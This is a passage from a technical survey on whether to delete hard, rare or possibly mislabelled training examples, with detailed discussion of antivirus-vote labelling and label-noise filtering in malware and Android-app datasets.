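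The added error depends on kinds with a frequency near 1/n. Feldman also proves that without such kinds, ignoring every example that is the only one of its kind adds almost no error, however many such examples there are. The added error is also smaller when labels may be wrong, because the theorem then multiplies τ by a margin, which is the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. For a two-class detector, if such an example has a 90% chance of a correct label, the margin is 0.8. At 50% it is zero, and there is no reason to fit the label. When a kind has many examples, the others can reveal that one label is wrong, and fitting that label may do harm.

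Applying the result to real data also requires assuming that fitting one example improves predictions on others of its kind. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

### Removing memorized images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They measured how much a network memorizes an example's label as

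P(correct on the example | trained with it) − P(correct on the example | trained without it).

The influence of a training example on a test example is the same difference, measured on the test example. Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs, so the researchers trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the roughly 2,800 networks that had trained on it with the roughly 1,200 that had not. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks.

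About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, only about a third more than the drop of about 2.6 points from removing the same number at random. That difference is smaller than the theory might suggest, but the removed images also included outliers and mislabelled images, which should be useless according to the theory.

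A narrower deletion had a clearer effect. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those 888 depended on a single training image. Deleting the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training data, had this effect:

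| | Full training set | Without the influential images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 test images | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 influenced test images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Nearly all of the 2.54-point loss came from the 888 images, and accuracy on the others barely changed. A loss concentrated in this way is easy to overlook in an average.

Some of the effect comes from how people collected the photographs. Pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same shoot. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were visually similar images from different sets. The experiment also doesn't measure how useful the remaining memorized images were. Over 18,000 CIFAR-100 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, and at most one in eighteen of them had a detectable effect on a test image.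 A kind of image that makes up 1 in 50,000 would appear in a test set of 10,000 only a fifth of the time, so many useful images would show no effect.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts its results as support. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped a network from memorizing while it trained on a version of ImageNet with some classes deliberately made rare. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. On classes with more images, it sometimes but not always did better than the ordinary network.

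### When deletion helps

Researchers prune data to get a smaller training set that works as well as the full one. They mostly delete easy examples, whereas a noise filter deletes hard ones. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, scored each image by the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the given label, averaged over ten networks a few epochs into training. They deleted the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

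Paul and colleagues sorted the images by score and trained on a window of 40% of them, which they slid from the easy end towards the hard end. Accuracy rose as the window moved, then fell when it took in the very hardest images. The best window left out about 500 of these, or 1% of the dataset, and it left out more when the researchers randomized 10% of the labels.

This is evidence for dropping a small number of extreme items, but the effect was weaker when Paul and colleagues kept more of the data. A security team that deletes 5% of its files keeps far more than 40%. Paul and colleagues also advise caution about excluding high-scoring examples without a validation set, and cite Feldman's argument.

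The best choice also depends on how much data there is. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a linear classifier that learns from examples labelled by another linear classifier, where a hard example is one close to the boundary between the classes. Keeping the hardest examples is better when data is plentiful, because the easy ones are redundant and show only roughly where the boundary is, but keeping the easiest is better when data is scarce. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. On ImageNet, networks trained on the hardest 80% of the images performed almost as well as networks trained on all of them.

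A newer theoretical paper, *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025), refines this result by comparing hard examples with a random selection, for small and large datasets and for good and poor labels. Keeping everything was best in every combination except plentiful data with good labels, where a small set of hard examples was best. For that case, *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) shows that with N features and far more than N examples, the optimum is to train on only the 2N hardest. For a linear detector with 1,000 features, that would be 2,000 files out of perhaps ten million. When data is scarce, the best subset is the easiest examples, or the full dataset if the difficulty score is poor.

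These results don't conflict with Feldman, because "hard" means something different in each case. In these linear models, the data forms one smooth distribution with no rare types, so the results apply to examples near the decision boundary and provide little evidence about a trojan that is unlike any other file.

Average results can also move in the opposite direction from results on hard cases. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published results for a language model trained on worked solutions and tested on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Across all questions, training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave 56.7% correct, while training on the full pool of 59,000 gave 53.3%. On the hardest questions, a different study reported 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different training data and scoring methods,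 but a team that looked only at the first result would have discarded data needed to do well on the hardest questions.

Work on image classes finds the same split. *DRoP* (2024) describes a pruning method with excellent average accuracy that failed badly on the worst class. Deleting images at random, with a quota for each class based on its difficulty, could give better worst-class accuracy than methods that chose individual images. *RCAP* (2026) finds that leading methods that prune during training still have this problem, even when every class has the same number of images. In CIFAR-10, for instance, cats and dogs are harder than other classes and end up with worse results. Sorscher and colleagues had found that every pruning score they tried worsened class imbalance, so they kept a minimum share of each class. Like Cleanlab's minimum for each class, these remedies work only if the labels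 identify the rare group.

### Adversarial training

The strongest evidence for deleting hard examples comes from adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered slightly to make it fail. Researchers then report standard accuracy, on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, on attacked ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images before adversarial training:

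| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Deleting the hardest fifth of the training images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points. Deleting more than about a fifth brought robust accuracy back down, and the gain was smaller when the attack could alter the images less. Lee and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that an attacker can easily change the features of hard images, so the network can fit those images only by memorizing them. A network trained without the 5,000 hardest images got almost none of them right under attack, so the improvement came from other images. Softening the labels of hard images, so that the network is not trained to be certain of them, gave a similar gain in robust accuracy with a smaller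 loss of standard accuracy.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, got a similar result by ranking images by how often the network classified them correctly under attack during training. They could remove the lowest-ranked 40% of CIFAR-10 and 60% of CIFAR-100 while losing less than a point of robustness. They inspected the low-ranked images and judged that wrong labels were not the main explanation. In ordinary training, however, the low-ranked half of CIFAR-10 gave higher standard accuracy than the high-ranked half.

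Wrong labels can also make a classifier easier to attack. A network that fits a mislabelled item gives the wrong answer in a small region around it, and an attacker can push nearby inputs into that region. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that a network trained on a simple two-class handwritten-digit problem became easier to attack as the share of wrong labels grew. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) found that human labellers' mistakes did less harm than the same number of random ones. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that, under moderate attacks, an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible robustness.

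As of late 2026, deleting the hardest examples can improve average performance, especially when many of them are mislabelled or the network is trained adversarially. The losses are mainly in accuracy on rare kinds of examples and on unaltered inputs. Nearly all the experiments used photographs, and the attacks changed pixels only within a small limit. Attackers who rewrite a program or rephrase a threat have no such limit, so the robustness gains may not transfer to security detectors.

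### When the argument should apply to a detector

These studies did not train malware or abuse detectors, so applying the long-tail argument to security is an inference. The argument should hold best where harm comes in many rare kinds that recur occasionally. Malware seems to fit, since nearly half of the families in EMBER2024 have five files or fewer. But those families hold at most 15,620 of the 3.2 million files, so a filter could delete them all and barely change the detector's average accuracy. Large families may also contain rare variants, which would make the tail heavier than this count suggests. The argument also requires labels that are right more often than not, so it does not cover malware in a new disguise that most antivirus engines miss.

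Rare harmless training examples matter more when a detector is allowed few false positives. Suppose odd but legitimate programs, such as a company's in-house tools, make up 0.5% of harmless files, and a noise filter has deleted all their training examples because they look malicious. If the detector then flags every such program, its accuracy on a balanced test set drops by only a quarter of a percentage point. But a team that allows 0.1% false positives would be at least five times over its limit. It would have to raise the detection threshold, and the detector would then miss every malicious file that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

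The benefit of fitting rare malicious items is less certain. Fitting one trojan might raise its family's score from 0.1 to 0.6, so the detector would catch the family at a threshold of 0.5 but still miss it at 0.95. Feldman's theorem counts classification errors and does not cover this effect of the threshold.

Attackers' ability to adapt matters most, because the theorem assumes that each kind of file will stay as common as it was when the data was collected. In the example of 100,000 malicious files, deleting the single examples made the detector miss 1.84% of future malware. If attackers find out which families get through and move a fifth of their output to them, the detector misses 20%. Keeping the examples would prevent that loss. It might also help against new mixtures of old tricks, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized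 rare examples help with new combinations of rare features. It would not help with the 1,840 rare families that never appeared in the collection, which attackers can also switch to.

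## Malware files that antivirus engines disagree on

Builders of malware datasets usually discard disputed files, which some antivirus engines flag and most do not, before a noise filter runs, so the filter usually isn't what removes them.

### Turning detections into labels

For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues collected a VirusTotal report on each file within a day of its first upload and queried the file again at least 90 days later. Files that looked harmless also needed a scan from at least 30 days after the upload. Using the latest detections, they labeled a file benign if no engine detected it and malicious if five or more unrelated engines did, and they discarded everything in between.

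Engines count as related if, for example, one company owns both or one product licenses another's technology. Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *MalDICT*, an earlier collection of malware, found 11 products that use Bitdefender's engine to some degree. Here is how the EMBER2024 rule would treat five invented files:

| File | Detections on day one | Detections on latest scan | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
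| Spreadsheet add-in | 0 | 0 | benign |
| Old worm | 48 | 51 | malicious |
| Trojan in a new disguise | 0 | 12, from unrelated engines | malicious |
| Game with aggressive adverts | 2 | 3 | discarded |
| Compressed installer | 7 | 7, four from products that share an engine | discarded |

The installer has seven detections, but only four are independent. The trojan got the right label only because the builders waited before labeling it. A rule applied on day one would have labeled it harmless.

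Joyce and colleagues then drew files at random, skipping near-duplicates, until they had 50,500 for each week. Because of this quota, files that the engines agree about replaced the disputed files they had discarded, so the dataset did not shrink.

MalDICT used antivirus output to tag 7.3 million malicious files with behaviours such as "ransomware". In a test, when one vote was enough to accept a tag, 66% of the tags were right and the researchers recovered 63% of the tags they should have found. With five votes, 97% were right but they recovered only 25%. They accepted the lower recovery because they wanted an accurately tagged dataset. The percentages don't carry over to EMBER2024, because these are behaviour tags rather than malicious-or-harmless labels and the reference tags also came from antivirus data, but requiring more votes probably involves the same trade-off there between accuracy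 and recovery.

### How much a threshold removes

LAMDA counts an app as malware from four detections. Haque and colleagues worked out how much malware would remain if they required more:

| Detections required | Malicious apps left | Loss compared with four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 369,906 | – |
| 5 | 324,927 | 12% |
| 7 | 241,690 | 35% |
| 10 | 155,376 | 58% |
| 13 | 111,350 | 70% |

Raising the threshold from four detections to ten, both of which researchers have used, removes 58% of the malware and none of the 638,475 harmless apps. Molina-Coronado and colleagues require seven detections, and under that rule 35% of LAMDA's malware would count as disputed (middle row).

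The table shows that about 22,000 apps in LAMDA have exactly nine detections, 35,000 have seven and 45,000 have four. If the number keeps rising as detections fall, LAMDA leaves out many apps by discarding those with one to three detections.

The loss is uneven over time, and LAMDA has little recent malware to train on. It has 41,648 malicious apps from 2022, 7,892 from 2023, 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025, compared with about 45,000 harmless apps from each of those years. Haque and colleagues attribute the decline to the four-detection rule and a shortage of recent samples in the repository they used, but they don't separate the two causes.

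### The objection

Raff and Nicholas criticise a stricter version of the rule, under which a file is malicious if more than 30% of engines flag it and benign if none do. With 70 engines, this discards any file with between 1 and about 20 detections. They think these are probably the most important files.

They argue that removing files antivirus engines disagree on raises measured accuracy, because only the easiest files remain in the test, and that the model never sees the border region between malicious and benign files in training. They add that the labels lean towards what antivirus products already recognise. The first EMBER dataset used this style of labelling, and its paper acknowledges that this made the dataset an easy one.

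The claim about measured accuracy follows almost by arithmetic, but the claim about training is harder to judge. Data-pruning theory partly supports the training claim, because it favours keeping examples near the decision boundary when data is plentiful and labels are good. Malware is plentiful, but disputed files lack good labels.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no published work had considered the bias from removing disputed apps, which they defined as apps with one to six detections. To measure this bias, they collected 100 harmless, 100 disputed and 100 malicious apps for every month from 2012 to 2019, 28,800 in all. They rebuilt eight published detectors, trained them on undisputed apps from 2012 to 2015, and ran them on the disputed apps from the same years. The table gives the share of apps that the three best detectors classified as harmless. The top and bottom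 rows come from the ordinary test.

| Detections | Drebin | DroidDet | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 69.6% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 43.7% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 37.9% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 32.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| 6 | 14.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| 7 or more | 4.7% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

Molina-Coronado and colleagues report that the detectors called about 35% of the disputed apps harmless on average. The plain average over all eight detectors is 39%, and most of the difference comes from one weak detector that called 62% of the apps harmless. These figures aren't error rates, because nobody knows which of the apps really are harmless. They do show that the detectors don't classify these apps consistently, which the ordinary test doesn't show. Drebin, which looks at features such as an app's permissions and the functions it calls,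 flags 4.3% of apps with no detections but 30.4% of apps with a single one. If most single-detection apps are harmless, they produce false alarms at about seven times the rate the ordinary test suggests.

### The case for discarding

Builders who discard disputed files can reply that a label resting on two or three detections is worth very little, and there is good evidence for this. Molina-Coronado and colleagues sent all their apps back to VirusTotal and compared the new labels with the old ones:

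| Original label | Harmless on rescan | Disputed on rescan | Malicious on rescan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (9,600) | 8,563 | 954 | 83 |
| Disputed (9,600) | 2,613 | 4,284 | 2,703 |
| Malicious (9,600) | 17 | 663 | 8,920 |

When rescanned, 27.2% of the disputed apps were classified as harmless, 28.1% as malicious, and about 44% were still disputed. Labelling them all malicious would have been wrong for about 49% of the settled apps, and labelling them all harmless would have been wrong for about 51%. In Feldman's analysis of rare examples, a learner has no reason to fit a label that is as likely to be wrong as right. A rule that used the exact number of detections would presumably do better than chance, but Molina-Coronado and colleagues do not break down the rescans by that number.

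The undisputed labels were much more stable. Only 100 of 19,200 apps switched between harmless and malicious, though about 8% moved into the disputed range.

In *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that use VirusTotal and tested the common ways of combining verdicts. According to Raff and Nicholas's summary, they found that verdicts fluctuate and settle only after several months, and that false alarms on new files are common enough to matter. They considered a single threshold at 15 detections or fewer a reasonable compromise. In *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide a dataset of daily verdicts on more than 14,000 files over a year.

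Engines' verdicts can change quickly, even on files first seen years ago. *Maat* compared scans of about 49,000 Android apps from 12 and 26 April 2019. Over those two weeks, at least one engine changed its verdict on almost 85% of the apps, and at least two did so on just over half. Most of these changes would not push an app across a detection threshold, but for an app with three detections, two changes are enough. VirusTotal also adds and removes engines, and it doesn't rescan files unless a user asks.

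The number of antivirus engines that flag an app can change substantially between scans. *Maat* describes a published dataset that labelled a loan calculator malicious and a second app with the same name, description and code harmless. The scans on file dated from 2013, when 14 of 60 engines flagged the first app and none flagged the second. In a 2018 rescan, 17 engines flagged each app. Six months later the counts were 11 and 10, and some well-known engines, including Kaspersky's and Microsoft's, still called both harmless. *Maat* concludes that the second app was adware, so it had been mislabelled until the rescan.

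*Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that changes in VirusTotal's set of scanners barely affect the labels of harmless apps and distort the labels of recent malicious apps the most. The paper advises researchers to rescan their apps and recalculate the best threshold, because one that was accurate one year may not be the next.

This evidence justifies distrusting a disputed label on the day of the scan. It is a weaker reason to delete the file, because more than half of Molina-Coronado and colleagues' disputed apps had an undisputed label in a later scan. A team that rescans before discarding files loses far fewer of them.

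Discarding files with intermediate detection counts also doesn't ensure that the remaining labels are correct. Attigah and Igbe (2026), in *MALET & Katalina*, applied the same cut-offs to macOS programs, with at least five detections for malware and none for the other group. They declined to call the second group benign. Only 25,835 of its 44,457 files passed checks on where the software came from, such as whether Apple had screened it or a trusted publisher had signed it. The remaining 18,622 files may be mostly harmless, but the only evidence for that is the absence of detections.

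One program linked to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation, appeared on VirusTotal in September 2023, and no engine flagged it until December 2024. A rule that waits 30 or 90 days before labelling a file would have labelled it harmless. Attigah and Igbe also examined 185 malicious files with identical structure, and the engines gave inconsistent verdicts on 143 of them. A rule that counts how many engines flag a file could label some of these similar files malware, label others harmless and discard the rest.

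A file like the Lazarus program may harm training more than one that antivirus engines disagree on, because noise filters struggle to find a wrong label when many similarly disguised files share it.

### Malware that every engine missed at first

No antivirus engine initially detected the 6,315 files in the EMBER2024 challenge set, but enough engines later did for the files to count as malicious. The benchmark detector's PR AUC was 0.5722 on these files, compared with 0.9971 on the ordinary test set.

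Part of that gap exists because malicious files make up half of the ordinary test but only 2% of the challenge test, which includes 303,000 harmless files. A detector that scored files at random would get about 0.5 on the ordinary test and 0.02 on the challenge test.

Rarity can't explain the whole gap, though. Joyce and colleagues ran another test with the same harmless files and 2,709 malicious ones from families that were absent from the training data. Malware made up less than 1% of that test, yet the detector still scored 0.8992. Files that evaded the antivirus engines were therefore much harder for the detector than files from families not in its training data. One likely reason is that the detector learned from the engines' verdicts, so it tends to miss the same files they do.

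Difficulty also varied by file type. Detectors trained on a single type scored 0.85 on challenge files written for Microsoft's .NET platform and 0.47 on 64-bit Windows programs.

Joyce and colleagues kept all the challenge files out of training, along with any near-duplicates from the same week. Their result therefore measures a gap but doesn't show whether training on such files would close it. The challenge set includes a file that went from no detections to twelve, but the five-engine rule discarded any file that went from none to three. As a result, the evasive malware that engines have only begun to notice is missing from the training set, the ordinary test set and the challenge set.

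### Whether training on disputed files would help

Molina-Coronado and colleagues relabelled their data with lower thresholds, counting an app as malware if it had at least one detection, then at least two, and so on up to six. They retrained the detectors each time. Drebin caught 73.1% of the malware with a threshold of one, 91.4% with four and 95.3% with the usual seven. Its false positive rates were 22.7%, 13.1% and 4.3%. The other detectors mostly improved too as the threshold rose, though less smoothly. These results may not settle whether detectors need the files that antivirus engines disagree on.

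The rise from 73.1% to 95.3% does not show that disputed apps spoil the training data, because the threshold appears to have set the labels of the test apps as well as the training apps. With a threshold of one, a detector has to flag apps that only one engine flagged, which is hard however it was trained. Part of the rise therefore probably comes from an easier test, and part may come from a better detector.

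A rough calculation can pull the two apart, because the published figures also show how the detectors trained without disputed apps handle them. The full collection has as many disputed apps as clearly malicious ones, so about half of the "malware" in the threshold-one test was probably disputed. Drebin trained without disputed apps flags 95.3% of the clear malware and 62.4% of the disputed apps, which comes to about 79% of an even mixture. Drebin trained with a threshold of one flagged 73.1%. The same sum for five detectors gives:

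| Detector | Trained without disputed apps: flagged (estimate) | Trained with them as malware: flagged | False positives without | False positives with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 79% | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| DroidDet | 79% | 75% | 9% | 24% |
| MaMaDroid | 79% | 76% | 9% | 20% |
| ICCDetector | 70% | 61% | 9% | 18% |
| BasicBlocks | 72% | 73% | 10% | 18% |

The false positive rates can be compared without assuming anything about the mix of disputed apps and clear malware, because no engine flagged the harmless test apps in either case. Training on disputed apps as malware roughly doubled the false alarms at best, and for Drebin it multiplied them by five. Four of the five detectors also seem to have caught fewer of the apps that at least one engine flagged. That estimate would be off if the threshold-one data held many more disputed apps than clear malware, but the disputed share would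 have to exceed two thirds to reverse the result for Drebin.

So labelling every disputed file malicious is a bad way to keep these files in the training data, as one would expect if about half of them are harmless. It is still unclear whether better labels would make them useful.

Haque and colleagues built ten versions of LAMDA, each with all the harmless apps but only the malware that had one exact number of detections, from four to thirteen. They trained and tested four kinds of model on each version. Scores did not rise with the number of detections, as they should have if apps with few detections were much harder to learn. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had an F1 score (an average of precision and the true positive rate that is pulled toward the lower of the two) of 0.85 for apps with four detections and 0.86 for apps with ten. Only the version with twelve detections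 stood out, at 0.69.

Age mattered far more. The same model trained on 2013 and 2014 apps with four detections scored 0.24 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.13 on later ones. Haque and colleagues conclude that changes in malware over time hurt detectors more than noise from the labelling threshold does. That may well be right for apps with four or more detections, but the experiment included none with one, two or three, so it offers no evidence about the files LAMDA discards. They also trained and tested each model on apps with the same count, so the results can't show whether adding low-count apps to the training data helps a model detect high-count ones, or the reverse.

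*Maat* has what the other experiments lack, which is a test set with labels that don't depend on counting engines. The researchers analysed 200 Android apps by hand, 100 of them from 2019 and 100 mostly older. They took 6,172 other apps, labelled these by several different rules, trained the Drebin detector on each version and tested it on the hand-labelled apps. They repeated this for ten scan dates between July and November 2019. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Averaged over the ten dates, they were:

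| A training app counts as malicious if | Apps from 2019 | Older apps |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 engine flags it | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| at least 4 engines flag it | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| at least 10 engines flag it | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| at least half of the engines flag it | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| a learned rule flags it | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The learned rule in the last row is one version of *Maat*'s own method. It trains a set of decision trees on the individual engines' verdicts for apps with known labels, so it can give more weight to reliable engines than to erratic ones.

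These rules keep every app in the training data and label those below the threshold as harmless. Raising the threshold from one to four changes the label of apps with one to three detections from malware to harmless. On the 2019 apps, that change alone raised the score from 0.26 to 0.74. Raising the threshold to ten, which also labels apps with four to nine detections as harmless, lowered the score to 0.39. The way disputed apps are labeled can therefore determine whether a detector performs well.

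The test sets are small, so a handful of apps can shift a score noticeably. *Maat* also found exceptions to the idea that better labels make better detectors. For example, two versions of the learned rule labelled the older apps about equally well, but the detectors trained on their labels differed clearly in performance. Detector performance also depended on the choice of features and learning method.

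None of these experiments trains one detector with disputed files and another without them, then tests both on the same independently labelled files. *Maat* could make this comparison with one more row in its results, for a detector trained without the apps that have one to three detections and tested on the same hand-labelled apps. A score of about 0.74 on the 2019 apps would mean that discarding the disputed apps works as well as labelling them harmless. A clearly lower score would mean that the detector had been learning something from the apps that LAMDA and EMBER2024 discard.

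## Suspected wrong labels and rare families in malware data

After the disputed files are removed, a noise filter can check the remaining files for wrong labels. Early tests on Android malware went well, but in most of them the researchers seem to have added the wrong labels themselves.

### Tests with planted errors

*Contaminant Removal for Android Malware Detection Systems* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2017) addresses unrecognised malware that ends up among the harmless training apps. Its system, PUDroid, takes the "malicious" labels as correct and treats all other apps as unlabelled. It assumes that analysts discover malware at random, so every malicious app has the same chance c of carrying its correct label. In the formula for label noise given earlier, this means b = 0 and a = 1 − c, and a model trained on the labels learns q = cp. PUDroid estimates c from the average score the model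 gives to known malware, then divides every score by c to recover p.

The data held 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps. Sun and colleagues moved randomly chosen malware into the harmless part of the training set and compared detectors with and without the correction. With three hidden malicious apps for every labelled one, c is 0.25, so even an obvious trojan scores about 0.25, below the usual threshold of 0.5. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, caught 8.69% of the test malware without the correction and 71.51% with it. When no malware had been moved, the correction made no difference.

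Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so a lower threshold should have had the same effect. For these runs, Sun and colleagues report only the share of malware caught, not how many false alarms came with the gain.

They also hid each of six large malware families in turn among the harmless apps, which is closer to what happens when engines miss a new disguise. For the two smallest, BaseBridge and GinMaster, the uncorrected detector had an F-measure of zero, while PUDroid reached an accuracy of a little over 45%. The uncorrected detector already worked on FakeInstaller, which behaves like much other malware, and PUDroid added about 10 points.

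In *Differential training*, Xu, Li and Deng (2021) use the loss during training to find suspicious labels. They train two identical networks on differently processed versions of the data, record each app's loss at every intermediate state, and flag the outliers. They found a significant portion of the wrong labels at several noise rates, and cleaning improved three Android detectors. The method needs most labels to be right, since otherwise the mislabelled apps would not be the outliers.

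MalWhiteout (2022) combines confident learning with several models and with relations between apps to reduce false flags, which are correct labels marked as wrong. It identified wrong labels with over 94% accuracy when 30% of the labels were wrong. Even if every mistake there was a false flag, more than 80% of its flags would be right. If it flagged correct labels at the same rate in a dataset with 1% wrong labels, only about one flag in ten would be right. Li, Cheng and colleagues, in *Mitigating emergent malware label noise in DNN-based Android malware detection*, call MalWhiteout the state of the art, but they study label errors on newly emerging malware, and those errors are unlikely to be random.

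### Real errors in Google Play data

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues planted nothing. Their 870,514 apps carry the "removed" and "stable" labels, which do not record why an app vanished. A model predicts the label from facts such as an app's permissions, its ratings and the days since its last update. They ran three detectors of suspicious labels over the whole dataset:

- Isolation Forest splits the data at random values of random features. It flags an app if a few splits are enough to separate it from the other apps with its label.
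- Neighbourhood Disagreement flags an app if most of its five nearest neighbours have the other label.
- Prediction Inconsistency flags an app if a logistic regression, trained on other apps, predicts the other label. The model whose performance they measured was of a different type (boosted decision trees), so that the filter would not simply delete whatever that model found difficult.

The detectors flagged 43,527, 232,125 and 264,694 apps respectively. All three flagged only 7,598 of the same apps, while at least one flagged 392,954, or 45% of the data. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues then deleted the flagged apps from the training set, retrained, and tested on an untouched test set. They also trained models on flagged apps alone. The table gives the test ROC AUC in both cases.

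| Flagged by | Training apps deleted | AUC after deletion | AUC when trained only on flagged apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no deletion) | 0 | 0.7908 | – |
| All three | 5,288 | 0.7899 | 0.2518 |
| Isolation Forest | 30,430 | 0.7882 | 0.6039 |
| Neighbourhood Disagreement | 162,690 | 0.7852 | 0.3642 |
| Prediction Inconsistency | 185,451 | 0.7681 | 0.2431 |
| At least one | 275,254 | 0.7690 | 0.3861 |

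No deletion rule beat the baseline, and a second training procedure gave the same result. The study included no significance tests, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Flipping the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged didn't help either.

The loss mostly grew with the number of apps deleted, but the choice of apps caused it, rather than the number. The study's model scored 0.7742 when trained on a sample of 2,000 unfiltered apps and 0.7941 when trained on 100,000. With 100,000 apps drawn from the data that Prediction Inconsistency had cleaned, it scored 0.7689, which is lower than with 2,000 unfiltered apps.

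Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. First, the apps on which all three detectors agree are under 1% of the data, too few to change an average much even if every label is wrong. Second, the larger flagged sets include difficult apps that the model needs to learn its decision boundary. Third, the test set contains the same kind of label errors as the training set, so some correct predictions would be scored as mistakes. They suggest checking a sample of flagged test apps by hand, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the cleaning is useless or the test labels are hiding its benefit.

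An invented example shows how the second reason could work. Suppose 95% of long-abandoned apps and 55% of rarely updated ones disappear from the store. The logistic regression predicts "removed" for both groups, so the filter deletes the apps that stayed, which are 5% of one group and 45% of the other. Every app left in both groups is labeled "removed", so the model can no longer learn that the first group is riskier, which it needs to know to rank apps. This happens even though no label was wrong. A malware detector that has to keep false positives very low depends even more on such differences in risk.

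### Were the flagged labels wrong?

A model trained only on the apps that all three detectors had flagged (3,021 in the part of the data used for this test) scored 0.2518 in the table, ranking the test apps nearly backwards. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues take this as evidence of systematic label errors, but add that it doesn't prove every flagged label wrong.

This is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks. Two of the three detectors pick out apps because their labels contradict the general pattern, so a model trained on those apps will learn the opposite pattern whether or not the labels are correct. In the invented example, the deleted apps are abandoned ones that stayed in the store. A model trained on these and on fresh apps that disappeared would rank apps backwards even if every label were correct. Isolation Forest, which doesn't look for contradictions between label and features,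 gave 0.6039. The same objection applies to the study's finding that flagged "stable" apps look neglected, with 580 days since their last update against 257 for ordinary stable apps.

Outside tools provide more convincing evidence. The study looked at removed apps that at least five VirusTotal engines detected and that Quark Engine, a separate analysis tool, rated at least a moderate risk. All three detectors had flagged 0.68% of all removed apps but only 0.29% of these confirmed ones, a ratio of 0.43. With a threshold of one engine, the ratio was 0.81. The flagged apps therefore show less sign of malware than other removed apps, as one would expect if many developers had withdrawn their apps voluntarily. They could also be apps that Google removed for spam, which antivirus engines would not detect. Among "stable" apps, an apparent effect in the other direction disappeared once the researchers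 adjusted for app age.

Many of the flagged labels are probably wrong as a guide to Google's enforcement, then, but deleting them did not give a better predictor.

### The rate of errors and their structure

If real errors are harder to clean than planted ones, they may also do more damage. Bai, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *AndroTruth* with 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families. They compared the family names in security analysts' published reports with those assigned automatically by the antivirus company Kaspersky and by AVClass2 and ClarAVy, two tools that combine the outputs of many antivirus engines. Kaspersky's name conflicted with the reports for 55% of the apps it named, AVClass2's for 43% and ClarAVy's for 37%.

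AVClass2 and ClarAVy gave the same wrong name to 25.38% of the 7,243 apps that both tools named. A cleaning step that keeps only the apps on which the tools agree would keep all of these errors. Some mistakes give malware the name of the family it developed from. For instance, ClarAVy labeled 145 samples of the banking trojan Godfather as Cerberus, its parent family.

Bai and colleagues then trained classifiers to name the family, using the same apps with four versions of the labels. The first was the analysts' labels. The second had random errors at the automatic source's error rate. The third had errors at that same rate, but between families that the source tends to confuse. The fourth was the source's own labels. They tested every classifier against the analysts' labels. The table gives one classifier's macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over families, so a small family counts as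 much as a large one.

| Source of errors | Analysts' labels | Random errors | Errors with the source's typical confusions | Source's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 90.1% | 54.5% | 37.2% | 20.6% |
| AVClass2 | 90.0% | 64.5% | 50.4% | 32.1% |
| ClarAVy | 89.9% | 69.2% | 57.9% | 36.7% |

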